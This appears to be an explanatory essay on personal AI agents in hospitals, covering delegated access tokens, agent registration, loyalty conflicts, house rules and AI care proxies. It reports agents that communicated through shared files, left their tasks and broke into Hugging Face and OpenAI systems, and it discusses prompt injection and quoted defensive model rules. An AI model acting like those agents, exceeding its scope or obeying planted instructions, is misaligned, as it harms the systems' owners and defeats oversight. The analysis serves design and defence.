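The hospital can have a confused deputy of its own. Suppose it uses an agent that can read every patient's record to answer portal messages. The patient's agent, whose notes from the ward round are muddled, asks whether "the scan" showed a tumour. The hospital's agent finds a scan that another patient, Mrs Hall, had that morning and answers from it.

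Token exchange suits this case well, because Jones and colleagues start from a server acting for a user. Before looking anything up, the hospital's agent would exchange the patient's token for one naming her as the user and the hospital's agent as the actor. The records system would then release only what she is allowed to see. A request for Mrs Hall's scan would fail, even if the hospital's agent had misunderstood the question or someone had deliberately misled it.

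This works because the records system can identify whose request it is serving. It is harder to apply inside the patient's own agent, because requests carry the same token whether they result from her instruction or from the web page's hidden text.

### Where the standards stand

Institutions can already build much of this for the agents they run themselves, but the standards for agents that patients and customers bring are less developed.

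NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) is planning a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues covers staff assistants, security agents and software development. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, but later phases could include individuals' agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. In November, the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "soliciting comments".

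NIST says it is easier to start inside an organisation, because an employer can register its own agents and issue and withdraw their credentials, but has little or no control over a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops replacements for passwords, is working on credentials that tie agents to their users, but this is also at an early stage.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, approved RFC 8693 as a proposed standard before today's AI agents existed. Newer Internet-Drafts apply it to agents, but anyone can submit a draft, and many never become standards. OpenAI notes that one of them, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, is an individual draft without IETF approval.

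Existing standards have a field for the acting party but no consistent way of filling it in across different kinds of token, so systems from different suppliers may not be able to interpret each other's tokens. The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes separate entries for the registered app, the person who gave permission and the agent using that permission. If suppliers adopted this, a hospital could tell one patient's copy of an agent from everyone else's. The April version of the draft had an expiry date of 1 November 2026.

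Shopping systems are further ahead, perhaps because someone loses money when an agent buys the wrong thing. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's payment protocol for agents, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a particular transaction. A patient could use a similar mandate to let her agent pay one hospital bill without giving it general access to her money.

*Provable Authority* also proposes a way to stop simultaneous payments from exceeding a spending limit. Suppose the patient allows $200 in total, and two copies of her agent each try to pay a $150 bill at the same moment. If both check the limit before either has paid, both payments go through and she spends $300. In the proposed system, the first request reserves $150 before it receives a single-use credential. The second request fails because only $50 is left. The same method could stop two agents from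 both requesting the last permitted refill of a drug.

### Admitting only registered agents

A token can show that a patient gave her agent access, but not necessarily that she is legally responsible for what it agrees to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to address this. It recommends that organisations admit agents, including those acting for customers, only if they are registered.

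An unregistered agent has been compared to a contractor who arrives without an engagement letter or insurance and plugs into the company's network. The organisation doesn't know which customer the agent acts for, whether she authorised it, how far its authority goes, or whether it is still the agent she set up. Existing identity checks don't help much because they identify the customer but provide no information about the software.

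Under AULA, an independent registry would record each agent and the person legally responsible for it. The patient's agent would carry a credential setting out what she had authorised it to do. The hospital would write its terms of service in a form that software could evaluate, and compare them with the agent's authority before each action. It could then allow the action, refuse it or refer it to the patient. The hospital would attach a licence to any information it sent back, setting out how the agent may use that information. If the patient withdrew the agent's authority, the credential would stop working.

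The proposal also covers commitments that a customer later disowns. Suppose the patient complains to her agent about the noise, and the agent accepts the portal's offer of a private room at $400 a night. When she gets the bill, she says she never agreed to the room. The hospital replies that the acceptance came from her account.

Blycha and colleagues see this as the mirror image of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In that 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If the agent were the customer's, the same reasoning would raise the question of whether the customer had authorised what it said. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations' current sign-up procedures produce no evidence either way.

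The patient may still owe the bill even though software accepted it. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows an automated program to form a contract without human review. In the Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2*, an error on Quoine's currency platform led trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. The Court of Appeal held the parties to the trades even though no human had reviewed them. The majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known and found no knowledge of the other side's mistake.

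That test suits a program that follows fixed rules. Nobody who built the patient's agent had her private room in mind, and Blycha and colleagues argue that relying on a programmer's intention becomes less realistic as agents act in ways their makers didn't foresee. The dissenting judge in *Quoine* would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error. Either approach requires evidence, which AULA would supply by recording what the patient authorised and what the agent did.

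If the patient's authorisation excluded spending, the hospital's software should have refused her agent's acceptance of the $400 charge or sent it to her, and the hospital would have a weak claim to the money. If it allowed "anything that helps me sleep", she and the hospital could still argue about what she meant. The record would settle even less about medical treatment, because a doctor has to explain an operation's risks to the patient herself, and evidence that she let her agent fill in forms doesn't show that she understood the risks.

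Blycha and colleagues say that an organisation can adopt the admission rule without waiting for others, because it only has to refuse unregistered agents. A shop could refuse them, but a hospital would need to give patients another way to get their information. The rule also stops only agents that declare themselves, so a strict rule could lead more people to share their credentials with agents. The paper lists participants outside the framework as a limitation and empirical validation as an open question.

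### Objections to registration

Registering agents could expose their users. A registry entry ties the agent to a named person, and if every hospital and clinic checks the entry with the same identity service, that service learns where the person goes for treatment. Regular checks from an HIV clinic would reveal a lot without containing any medical data. South and colleagues suggest credentials that let the user disclose only the facts a particular service needs. RFC 8693 also allows tokens that identify the user by a pseudonym.

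AULA's credentials would reduce this exposure because the hospital could verify them without contacting the registry each time. But the hospital might not learn immediately that the patient had revoked one. Frequent checks with the registry let the hospital detect revocation sooner, but also give the registry more information about her life. Credentials that expire quickly are a compromise between prompt revocation and privacy.

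Large providers would also find registration easier. South and colleagues note that a vendor could register each agent automatically when the user creates it. Someone with Muse or Dots might never notice this step, but someone who runs OpenClaw at home would have to register the agent herself. If hospitals then accepted only agents from vendors they had heard of, they could shut out a new company with a more careful agent. Blycha and colleagues expect every organisation that adopts the rule to press others to register, which would make being left out more harmful.

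A hospital could issue an access token itself to whichever agent the patient chooses, as it already does with health apps. It knows who the patient is, so it doesn't need an outside registry to connect her with her agent. A registry would be more useful to an organisation that has never dealt with the customer, or in a dispute about who must pay.

Neither a token nor a registry entry shows how an agent behaves. The agents that disclosed private details in the privacy tests could all have had valid credentials. A token doesn't limit what the patient's agent overhears on the ward, or what it does with a blood result it has legitimately read. The agent can send the result to her brother through a messaging app, which the portal doesn't control. Even if the agent is registered, its own records may not reveal this. Blycha and colleagues explain that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody has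 altered an entry, but not that every action was logged. They propose routing everything the agent does through a checkpoint that records it first. A hospital can require that of its own agents, but not of the patient's agent, which runs on her computer or her vendor's servers.

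## Whose rules should the agent follow when its user and the institution disagree?

The hospital's portal can refuse a request from a patient's agent, but it can't make the agent pause its microphone or keep Mrs Hall's scan out of its notes. Whether the agent does these things depends on how it handles disagreements between the patient and the hospital. A developer could build it to serve only its user, within the law; to obey the institution while on the premises; or to serve its user within the limits set by the institution's legitimate rules.

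### Serving only the user

The best support for undivided loyalty comes from agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as lawyers and brokers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to software. A human agent must follow the lawful instructions of the person they represent, called the principal, and act loyally for that person's benefit. The agent may not help the other side in a transaction or use the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. No principal can write instructions for every situation, so the duty of loyalty also guides the agent where there are none.

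A patient has good reason to want an agent that is loyal to her. She is ill, the hospital will bill her, and she may one day sue it. She might tell her agent that she is thinking of complaining about a nurse, but she would be unlikely to do so if the agent could take the hospital's side. The hospital can protect itself in other ways, such as talking to her or limiting what the patient portal releases.

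The vendor may compete for the agent's loyalty more than the hospital does. Kolt points out that profit-making companies build the most advanced agents, which don't by default show users the "single-minded loyalty" expected of a human agent. For example, an agent might use what the patient says to train new models. One remedy Kolt discusses is to presume that an agent is disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user.

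An agent that is loyal to its user within the law protects bystanders only as far as the law does, and in some states the law may not protect Mrs Hall at all. Under agency law, agents should be honest with third parties too, so loyalty doesn't excuse deceit.

### Obeying the institution on its premises

Visitors to a hospital follow its rules even when they disagree with them, and their agents could do the same. The hospital is responsible for everyone in the building and knows about risks that one patient can't see. Its staff also have no time to negotiate with 40 agents with different settings.

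This argument is strongest for employees. A nurse acts for the hospital and must follow its lawful instructions. If she passes part of her work to a personal AI agent, that is close to appointing a subagent. Kolt explains that an agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. The nurse's AI agent therefore has no right to ignore the hospital's rules about her work. In a dispute over her pay, however, the hospital is the opposing party, and she needs an agent that keeps what she tells it confidential.

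A patient doesn't work for the hospital. If her agent obeyed the hospital, the hospital could order it to report what she says about the staff. Obeying the institution would also make the agent easy to attack, because anyone who could impersonate the institution could control it.

### Accepting house rules as limits

A trial lawyer argues for the client but follows the court's rules. Similarly, the patient could set the agent's goals while the hospital restricted its methods. The agent would accept a rule that protects other people or keeps the ward running, but it wouldn't accept new tasks from the hospital. It would also tell the patient about any rule it followed.

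Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, is mainly about how much work a system needs to achieve something, but it also argues that agents should leave authority over their commitments with their users. An agent should refer any proposed change in its role back to its user, including directions from people it wasn't assigned to follow. Otherwise, requests passed from agent to agent could gradually redirect their work to purposes that nobody authorised. On a ward, for example, the hospital's scheduling agent might ask a patient's agent to remind other patients' agents about their scans, which is harmless but isn't something the patient agreed to let her agent do for the hospital.

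Sunehag ran no experiment, but he describes an incident that supports his argument. OpenAI and outside investigators reported in August 2026 that agents in hundreds of separate training and test runs had used shared files as message boards. Agents that read the messages left their own tasks and joined unauthorised projects, which led to break-ins at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in OpenAI's own research systems.

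Referring everything to the user takes time, though. If the patient is asleep when the doctors reach Mrs Hall, an agent that waits for an answer will record the whole conversation. It could instead pause recording and ask afterwards, since the patient can easily restart it.

Deciding which rules are legitimate is difficult. A hospital could present a ban on recording as a privacy measure when it really wants to keep patients from gathering evidence of poor care. If the agent pauses recording whenever staff ask, the patient may lose the recording she most needs. The agent should at least note who asked and when, so that she can challenge the request later.

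### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these already answer part of the question. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) and the user. Other people in the conversation, other agents, documents and search results are "non-principal parties". In the web version of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith explain that Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, but for third parties it should give weight to their interests. A patient's agent built on Claude should therefore take Mrs Hall's privacy into account, even though neither she nor the nurse can give it orders.

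In Anthropic's example of a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate to the other side but not represent its interests. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous, but it needn't follow their instructions. If an email contains an instruction, Claude should treat the instruction as information and decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

If the hospital supplies the agent, it becomes the operator. Claude should generally follow the operator when the operator's goals conflict with the user's, unless doing so would keep the user from urgent help or seriously harm third parties. Claude could therefore treat "no recording in shared rooms" as an instruction in the hospital's app but only as information in the patient's own app.

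OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command that ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says these sources include OpenAI, developers and users. A hospital that is none of these has no obvious rank. The 2024 version of the Model Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat instructions in files and tool outputs as information rather than as commands to follow.

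OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should now consider the circumstances of the people affected and follow relevant social and professional norms. Those norms could include a ward's custom of putting phones away during other patients' consultations. However, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

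Both companies describe how they intend their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

### Three requests on the ward

The three approaches lead to different answers when somebody other than the user asks the agent for something.

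| Request | An agent that serves only its user | An agent that obeys the institution | An agent that accepts house rules as limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks it to stop listening | Continues unless the user agrees or the law requires it to stop | Stops | Pauses, then asks the user |
| A posted notice orders agents to hand over their logs | Refuses | Hands them over | Refuses and tells the user |
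| The hospital's billing agent asks what the user could afford to pay | Refuses unless an answer would help her | Answers | Refuses unless the user approves |

Pausing for the nurse usually does the patient little harm. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to obey when the company asks it to pause or stop, because stopping is rarely harmful and the ability to stop a model is an important safeguard. But a patient with hearing loss may be following her doctors through the agent's transcript, and a pause during her own consultation would leave her unable to follow what they say. Her agent should pause only when the staff turn to Mrs Hall. It shouldn't tell the nurse it has stopped if it hasn't.

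The hospital may have a good reason to want the logs, for example to find out how Mrs Hall's diagnosis reached a stranger. But they also contain the patient's messages to her brother and her complaints about the staff. The hospital can ask the patient for the relevant part or go to court. That takes longer, but she can't take back the logs once her agent has handed them over.

Answering the billing agent's question could cost her money. Suppose the bill is $6,000, the hospital would settle for $2,500, and she could raise at most $5,000. If her agent gives the true figure, she may pay $2,500 more than she needed to. It shouldn't give a false figure either. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, though it may decline to reveal something. Sometimes an answer would help her, because non-profit hospitals in the United States must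 have a financial assistance policy, and eligibility usually depends on income. So the agent should ask her whether she wants to apply.

An agent that obeys the hospital serves the patient badly on both the logs and the bill. The other two approaches lead to largely the same results in those cases but differ over the microphone, where the agent's loyalty to its user harms Mrs Hall. Accepting house rules as limits is therefore the better choice for patients' agents, because it protects her and takes little from the user. An employee's agent should go further and obey the employer's lawful rules about work.

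### Why a genuine rule looks like an attack

Training that protects agents from prompt injection may also make them ignore an institution's rules. Developers teach a model to continue its user's task when it encounters instructions from elsewhere. A sign that reads "AI agents: stop recording in this room" resembles an attack because a stranger wrote it, addressed it to agents and wants them to change what they are doing. The model may therefore ignore it. If the developer relaxes the training, an attacker can use a similar sign to manipulate agents.

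Agents can give too little or too much weight to text that doesn't come from their user. In the booking tests by Zhou and colleagues, a warning was far less effective in a colleague's email than in the user's own instruction. In the incident that Sunehag describes, notes in shared files drew agents away from their tasks. Those agents also recognised that hacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but this very rarely limited what they did. An agent may therefore recognise an institution's genuine rule and still break it.

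How much proof an agent needs should depend on what the rule asks for. Let *p* be the probability that a rule is genuine, *B* the benefit of following a genuine one and *H* the harm of following a fake. Following it is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B)

Suppose pausing the microphone does 10 units of good if the sign is genuine and 1 unit of harm if it is fake. The agent should then pause if the sign has more than a 1 / 11 ≈ 9% chance of being genuine. If handing over the logs does 1 unit of good if the request is genuine and 100 units of harm if it is fake, the agent should be more than 100 / 101 ≈ 99% sure the request is genuine before handing them over. These values are invented, but they show why a handwritten sign might be enough to justify a pause, while a printed letterhead might not be enough to justify handing over the logs.

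Anthropic makes a similar distinction when a user's message includes text that claims to come from the operator. Claude should be wary if the text tries to unlock new behaviour, but can be less wary if it asks for more caution. For example, Claude can obey a request not to swear, because it would follow the same request from the user.

Restrictions can cause harm, however. A fake notice that forbids agents to discuss drug interactions could stop a patient from getting a warning she needs.

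### House rules that software can check

Websites have had machine-readable rules for software since 1994. A file called robots.txt lists the pages that automated visitors, such as search engine crawlers, should not visit. Compliance is voluntary, and the formal standard states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

A hospital could publish a stronger version with a digital signature:

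1. The hospital writes its rules in a fixed format, such as "shared room: microphone off while staff speak to another patient", and signs the file with a secret key.
2. The patient's phone receives the file when she checks in or joins the Wi-Fi.
3. Ordinary software in the agent's app, not the language model, checks that the signature belongs to the hospital and that nobody has altered the file.
4. The app changes the agent's settings and tells the patient, who can object to the hospital.

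This would distinguish the hospital's sign from an attacker's, because the model would never have to interpret free text. But a signature proves only who wrote a rule. A hospital could sign an order to hand over logs as easily as a rule about microphones, so the format should allow only restrictions from an agreed list. The phone also can't easily detect when the doctors have moved to the next bed, so a nurse might still have to press a button.

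Vendors would have to support the format, and experience with web browsers suggests they may need a legal reason to do so. Most websites ignored "Do Not Track", a browser setting that let users request not to be tracked across the web. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, was backed by California's privacy law. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, ignored this signal.

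No one seems to have published a test of signed house rules for personal agents in a shared room. The registration scheme proposed by Blycha and colleagues also uses terms that software can evaluate, but it hasn't been tried in practice either. A useful experiment would show agents both genuine and forged rules, and count how often they follow the forged ones and ignore the genuine ones. If the test used only forgeries, an agent that ignored every rule would get a perfect score.

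A hospital could ask patients to give their agents the instruction themselves. OpenAI's Dots let users set limits through Custom Rules and make a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). An admissions leaflet could suggest a rule for the patient to paste in, such as "Pause whenever staff are talking to someone else". Because the rule would come from the user, the agent's defences against prompt injection would not block it. The patient could still refuse to add the rule or delete it later, and the agent might misjudge who is speaking.

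### When the user is unconscious

Suppose the patient gets worse on Wednesday night and the doctors sedate her. Her agent keeps working because it runs in a data centre. It has standing permission to answer the ward and update her brother, so it might tell a nurse, in the patient's name, that she is comfortable. Sunehag's rule no longer works because the agent has nobody to refer questions to.

More people should be able to stop the agent than to direct it. The hospital can suspend its access to the portal, and a nurse can move or silence the phone as she would any belonging that disturbs the ward. The vendor can stop the agent altogether, but it would have to verify any request to do so, since a stranger could falsely report that a patient is unconscious. The patient's brother may know her passcode and could use it to give the agent new instructions, but knowing the passcode doesn't give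 him legal authority to act for her.

A sensible default would be for the agent to stop writing in her name and sharing her information as soon as the hospital records that she can't make decisions. The portal could enforce part of this by treating her condition as a change of setting and narrowing the agent's permissions. Only someone with legal authority to act for her could then give the agent new instructions, and only within that authority. The agent should keep its notes and perhaps one way to send staff a warning clearly marked as coming from software. If it has read the letter about her reaction to contrast dye, she could be harmed if it can't alert them. The permissions she gave the agent would return when she woke up and could make decisions again.

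An AI agent can't be a patient's health proxy, the person with legal authority to make medical decisions for her when she can't. Kolt cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, under which a legal agent must be a person, an organisation, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. Software is none of these. English law is stricter about health decisions, and anyone who holds a lasting power of attorney for them must be an individual aged 18 or over. If the patient wrote "my agent decides", doctors could at most treat the AI agent's notes as evidence of what she wanted.

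### Training an AI proxy

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked people in Singapore to imagine giving an agent this role. They held four workshops on advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The 15 participants were all over 40, and most had experienced life-limiting illness themselves or through someone close to them.

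Each participant trained ACPAgent, a prototype that used the language model GPT-4o. They chose the activities and goals that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. For each, they decided whether to have CPR (an attempt to restart the heart), saw the agent's recommendation and said whether they agreed. Their answers and comments shaped the agent's advice in the next round.

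Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after seeing its recommendation. The agent matched their original choice in only 56 cases, or about 75%. The lower figure matters more for an unconscious patient, who can't hear the agent's reasons and change her mind. Going by the paper's list of decisions, giving everyone the majority's answer to each scenario, with no personalisation, would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, although nobody would know the majority in advance.

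Human proxies aren't reliable either. Sim and colleagues cite research in which proxies misrepresented patients' wishes about a third of the time. One participant recalled panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted. The error rates for proxies and the agent come from different tasks, so they don't show that the agent would do better.

The participants imagined four roles for such an agent: drawing out their values to support a decision, teaching them by rehearsing difficult situations, acting as a legal proxy, or acting as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. One woman preferred the agent to doctors, who she thought would have to attempt CPR, and to relatives who want the patient to live "no matter what". A man who had agreed with the agent in four of the five scenarios still said that a decision about life support was too painful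 to leave to a bot. He also said his trust would depend on who owned the agent, which is the same worry about divided loyalty that Kolt raises.

Sim and colleagues think the legal roles are feasible only if the law changes. For the next five to ten years, they favour an advocate that presents the patient's recorded wishes and reasoning without replacing human oversight. Their evidence is limited to a small group, single sessions and simplified cases. They also note that calling the agent personalised may have increased trust in it. One participant found it too agreeable to help him think through a scenario.

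The patient on the ward could use her agent as such an advocate before she needs one. She could name her sister as her health proxy, have the agent prepare dated notes of what she has said about resuscitation, and check them while she is well. Her sister could later ask the doctors what has changed since then and decide whether the notes still apply.

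## How do the possible policies compare in a hospital and an office?

An agent can follow a hospital's rules only if the hospital has written some. The hospital can choose from five policies and may want different ones for the microphone and the portal.

Under prohibition, nobody may use a personal agent in the building or connect one to its systems. Several firms banned OpenClaw, and some US health systems forbid patients to record visits, which rules out part of what an agent does. In October, a spoof notice spread online in China asking patients with an AI diagnosis not to seek a doctor's opinion as well (吕, 林 and 陈, 2026, *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？*, on the business news site Yicai). Xie, Liu and Liu doubt that a complete ban on patients' AI tools would be feasible or desirable in many settings (*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*).

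If a hospital tolerates agents without setting rules, each nurse and patient must decide what to do. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient-generated AI* reports that Confluence Health in Washington State had no system-wide policy on AI content from patients when its chief medical information officer spoke to the trade press. But after a newspaper article led patients to ask about Confluence's own recording software, it gave clinicians scripted answers.

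Rules by place and activity let an agent do only certain things in certain rooms. The ban on smart glasses in Philadelphia's courts is a simple version. Virginia Hospital Center has guidance for one activity, discussing AI's advice with staff. The hospital coaches clinicians to say that AI can help patients prepare questions but doesn't provide a diagnosis. A full set of rules would also cover microphones, records and the network.

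A hospital that admits only registered agents refuses any agent it can't connect to a known person. The registry Blycha and colleagues describe is still a proposal, and hospitals' existing app connections don't necessarily identify the agent behind an app. Registration would also be a lot of work for hospitals that can't yet list their own AI tools. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the tools in use.

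Finally, a hospital can supply its own assistant and ask patients to use that instead. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut introduced one called PatientGPT in March 2026, and Atlantic Health (2026) in New Jersey announced its own version in August. Epic has built a similar tool, Ask Emmie, into its patient portal.

### The two-bed room under each policy

The patient with the bedside agent wants notes on her own ward round and an explanation of the new antibiotic. Mrs Hall, in the next bed, wants her scan to stay private.

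| Policy | Notes on the patient's ward round | The question about the antibiotic | Mrs Hall's scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | She relies on her memory or hides the phone | She has to notice the problem and ask a nurse herself | Private if everyone obeys |
| Tolerance without rules | The agent takes them | The agent writes in her name, and the nurse may not realise | Recorded unless somebody thinks to object |
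| Rules by place and activity | The agent takes them | The agent sends a labelled message after she approves it | Private if somebody pauses the microphone |
| Registered agents only | The agent takes them | The portal identifies the agent and limits what it can do | Recorded, because registration doesn't control the microphone |
| Hospital's assistant instead | She depends on what the hospital records and shares | The assistant reads her chart and can involve her care team | Private if she stops using her own agent |

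A ban protects Mrs Hall best if patients obey it, but a narrower rule may come close. Suppose that in the earlier made-up hospital, with 40 agents and ten improper disclosures a day, eight of the ten come from conversations overheard in shared rooms. If 70% of users obey a ban, it prevents about seven disclosures a day, but 28 people lose the agent's help. Suppose the hospital instead requires users to pause the agent while staff talk to a neighbour, and this works three times out of four. That prevents six disclosures a day, and everyone keeps the agent. But if staff and patients remember the pause only one time in four, it prevents just two, and the ban looks much better. A hospital should find out how often people remember to pause their agents before it relies on this rule.

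### What patients lose when the hospital refuses

Nobody files an incident report when a patient forgets what the doctor said, so a hospital can easily overlook what a ban costs.

Patients immediately forget 40 to 80% of the medical information they are given, according to a 2003 review by Roy Kessels, *Patients' memory for medical information*. In Cedars-Sinai's *How to Use AI Before Your Doctor Visit* (2026), Alen Voskanian, a primary care doctor and executive at the Los Angeles health system, compares AI to a relative who comes along as the patient's "auxiliary brain". One patient's AI picked two questions to ask first and others to ask if there was time. A ban would most hurt patients with no relatives nearby.

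Translation is a harder case. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that about 78% of Americans in an October Pew survey were open to AI translating information for patients, but that doesn't show the translations are accurate. In a 2012 study of emergency visits by Spanish-speaking families, Flores and colleagues judged that 22% of untrained interpreters' errors could have had clinical consequences, compared with 12% of professionals' errors. An agent that nobody has tested on medical conversations may be no better than an untrained interpreter. It shouldn't replace the hospital's interpreter when a patient consents to surgery, but it can help her ask for another blanket at night.

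Some evidence suggests that AI helps patients speak up for themselves. Physicians Practice's *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (2026) cites a West Health and Gallup survey in which 46% of recent users said AI had made them more confident about asking a provider questions. The figure measures confidence, not whether they got better care. Some users also have few alternatives. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) cites a poll by the health research group KFF in which about one in five cited being unable to get an appointment or having no regular provider.

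A ban on agents may greatly harm a few disabled patients, so averages are a poor measure of how it affects this group. A blind patient, for example, might have to wait for staff to read her a consent form. The hospital has to ask disabled patients individually what they use an agent for.

Agents can also give dangerous advice. 吕 and colleagues describe a man in his thirties in Henan province who entered his symptoms into an AI tool and bought medicine based on its answer. He arrived at the emergency department with liver enzymes more than ten times the normal limit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* reports that patients of Jason Goldman, a Florida internist, have cited chatbots to justify stopping cholesterol drugs. A hospital ban would do little to prevent such cases, because people can follow the advice at home. It might also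 make them less willing to tell their doctor about the advice.

Admitting agents can be unfair to patients who don't have one. Xie and colleagues warn of an "attention gradient", in which doctors spend more time on patients who arrive with detailed AI summaries. They recommend that hospitals set priorities by medical need and offer everyone standard symptom forms, with help from staff and interpreters. On the ward, a nurse who answers 12 messages from one patient's agent should still check on Mrs Hall, who has sent none.

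### Which activity, in which place?

An agent can use the portal while the phone is elsewhere, so the table lists proposed rules for each activity in each place. Restricted areas are those where the hospital already controls who and what may enter, such as operating theatres and drug storerooms.

| Activity | Private room | Shared room | Restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Yes, once staff know and any required consent is in place, because no other patient is there | Only during the user's own care, because the neighbour hasn't agreed | No, because staff may discuss several patients and can't stop to check a phone |
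| Reading one's own record | Yes, through limited access, because the information is the patient's | Yes, but on screen or through headphones, because the neighbour could hear results read aloud | Yes, from outside the area, because the agent doesn't need a device in the room |
| Sending requests | Yes, if the patient approves each one, because the agent may have missed an allergy | Yes, if she also checks for the neighbour's details, because the agent may have mixed up the two patients | Not until she leaves, because she may be sedated and unable to approve |
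| Dealing with staff | Yes, if messages are labelled as software, because staff need to know when to check with her | Yes, in labelled text, because a spoken exchange would carry to the next bed | Only an urgent safety warning to staff outside, because interruptions can endanger a procedure |
| Joining the network | Guest Wi-Fi only, because this keeps the agent away from medical equipment | Guest Wi-Fi that separates users' devices, because a hijacked agent could attack the neighbour's phone | No, because she doesn't need a connection there and a fault could affect equipment |

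The hospital has the least freedom in the second row because of the rules on information blocking. It also needs a way to make exceptions. For example, if a deaf patient follows speech through her agent's transcript, staff could agree before a procedure which device she may keep and when it must be off. Visitors can follow the same rules for listening and Wi-Fi, but their agents have no reason to open a patient's record unless the patient has given them access.

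A separate, limited login for agents would help the hospital enforce the rules on records and requests, which a nurse can't check from the bedside.

### Can the hospital's assistant replace the patient's?

PatientGPT might serve the patient better than her own agent when she asks about the antibiotic. With her permission, PatientGPT reads her record in Hartford's Epic system, according to HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026). It can ask follow-up questions, book an appointment or direct her to Hartford's 24-hour virtual care. Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT* reports that it can also identify possible drug interactions.

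The hospital can supervise this tool in ways it can't supervise a personal agent. A second AI agent reviews PatientGPT's conversations for quality and safety, and checks whether urgent ones were routed correctly or need a clinician. Patients' conversations can also go to their care team. If PatientGPT repeatedly misread allergy letters, Hartford could correct or suspend it for everyone.

PatientGPT is still new. People had held nearly 400 conversations with it by May, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). Hartford plans to have invited more than a million adults to try it by the end of 2026, but the people it invites may not switch. Most people who use AI for health questions choose general tools such as ChatGPT over hospitals' own, according to EMARKETER's *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized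 health guidance*.

Ask Emmie offers more confidentiality because the patient's care team can't see the transcripts, though it also uses her chart and can queue her for a virtual visit, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*. Trevor Berceau, a research director at Epic, described this as a trade-off. Sharing transcripts could improve appointments, but a quarter of patients in one survey preferred to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms.

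Suppose the patient now asks whether to complain about a nurse or seek a second opinion at another hospital. The hospital has an interest in both answers, and it decides what its assistant is for. Palmer (2026) reported in STAT News that a small number of hospitals want to win back conversations from commercial chatbots, and that their own tools can "funnel patients toward care in their own system". That is convenient when the patient needs that hospital's care. It doesn't mean that PatientGPT gives biased advice, but a patient can't easily find out whether it left out a better or cheaper clinic.

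The patient can also keep using her own agent when she moves between hospitals. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that Anthropic's Claude, for example, can receive records through services such as HealthEx and Apple Health, but warns that the terms favour the vendor. If the patient later disputes her treatment, the hospital, as the other party, holds any notes in its own assistant.

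### Patient control or validated tools?

Adrian Gropper, who works on an open-source medical assistant called MAIA, wants patients to control the AI used in their care. In *The Patient Control Imperative*, he argues that hospitals and the companies that make record software share an interest in using AI to control both doctors and patients. He imagines a doctor typing into an AI tool that the employer has tuned for billing and throughput, while the patient's complete history goes unused. He wants patients to choose and pay for their own AI, with software anyone can inspect and data centres they can switch between. He distrusts the big AI companies just as much, which he believes want patients' records as training data.

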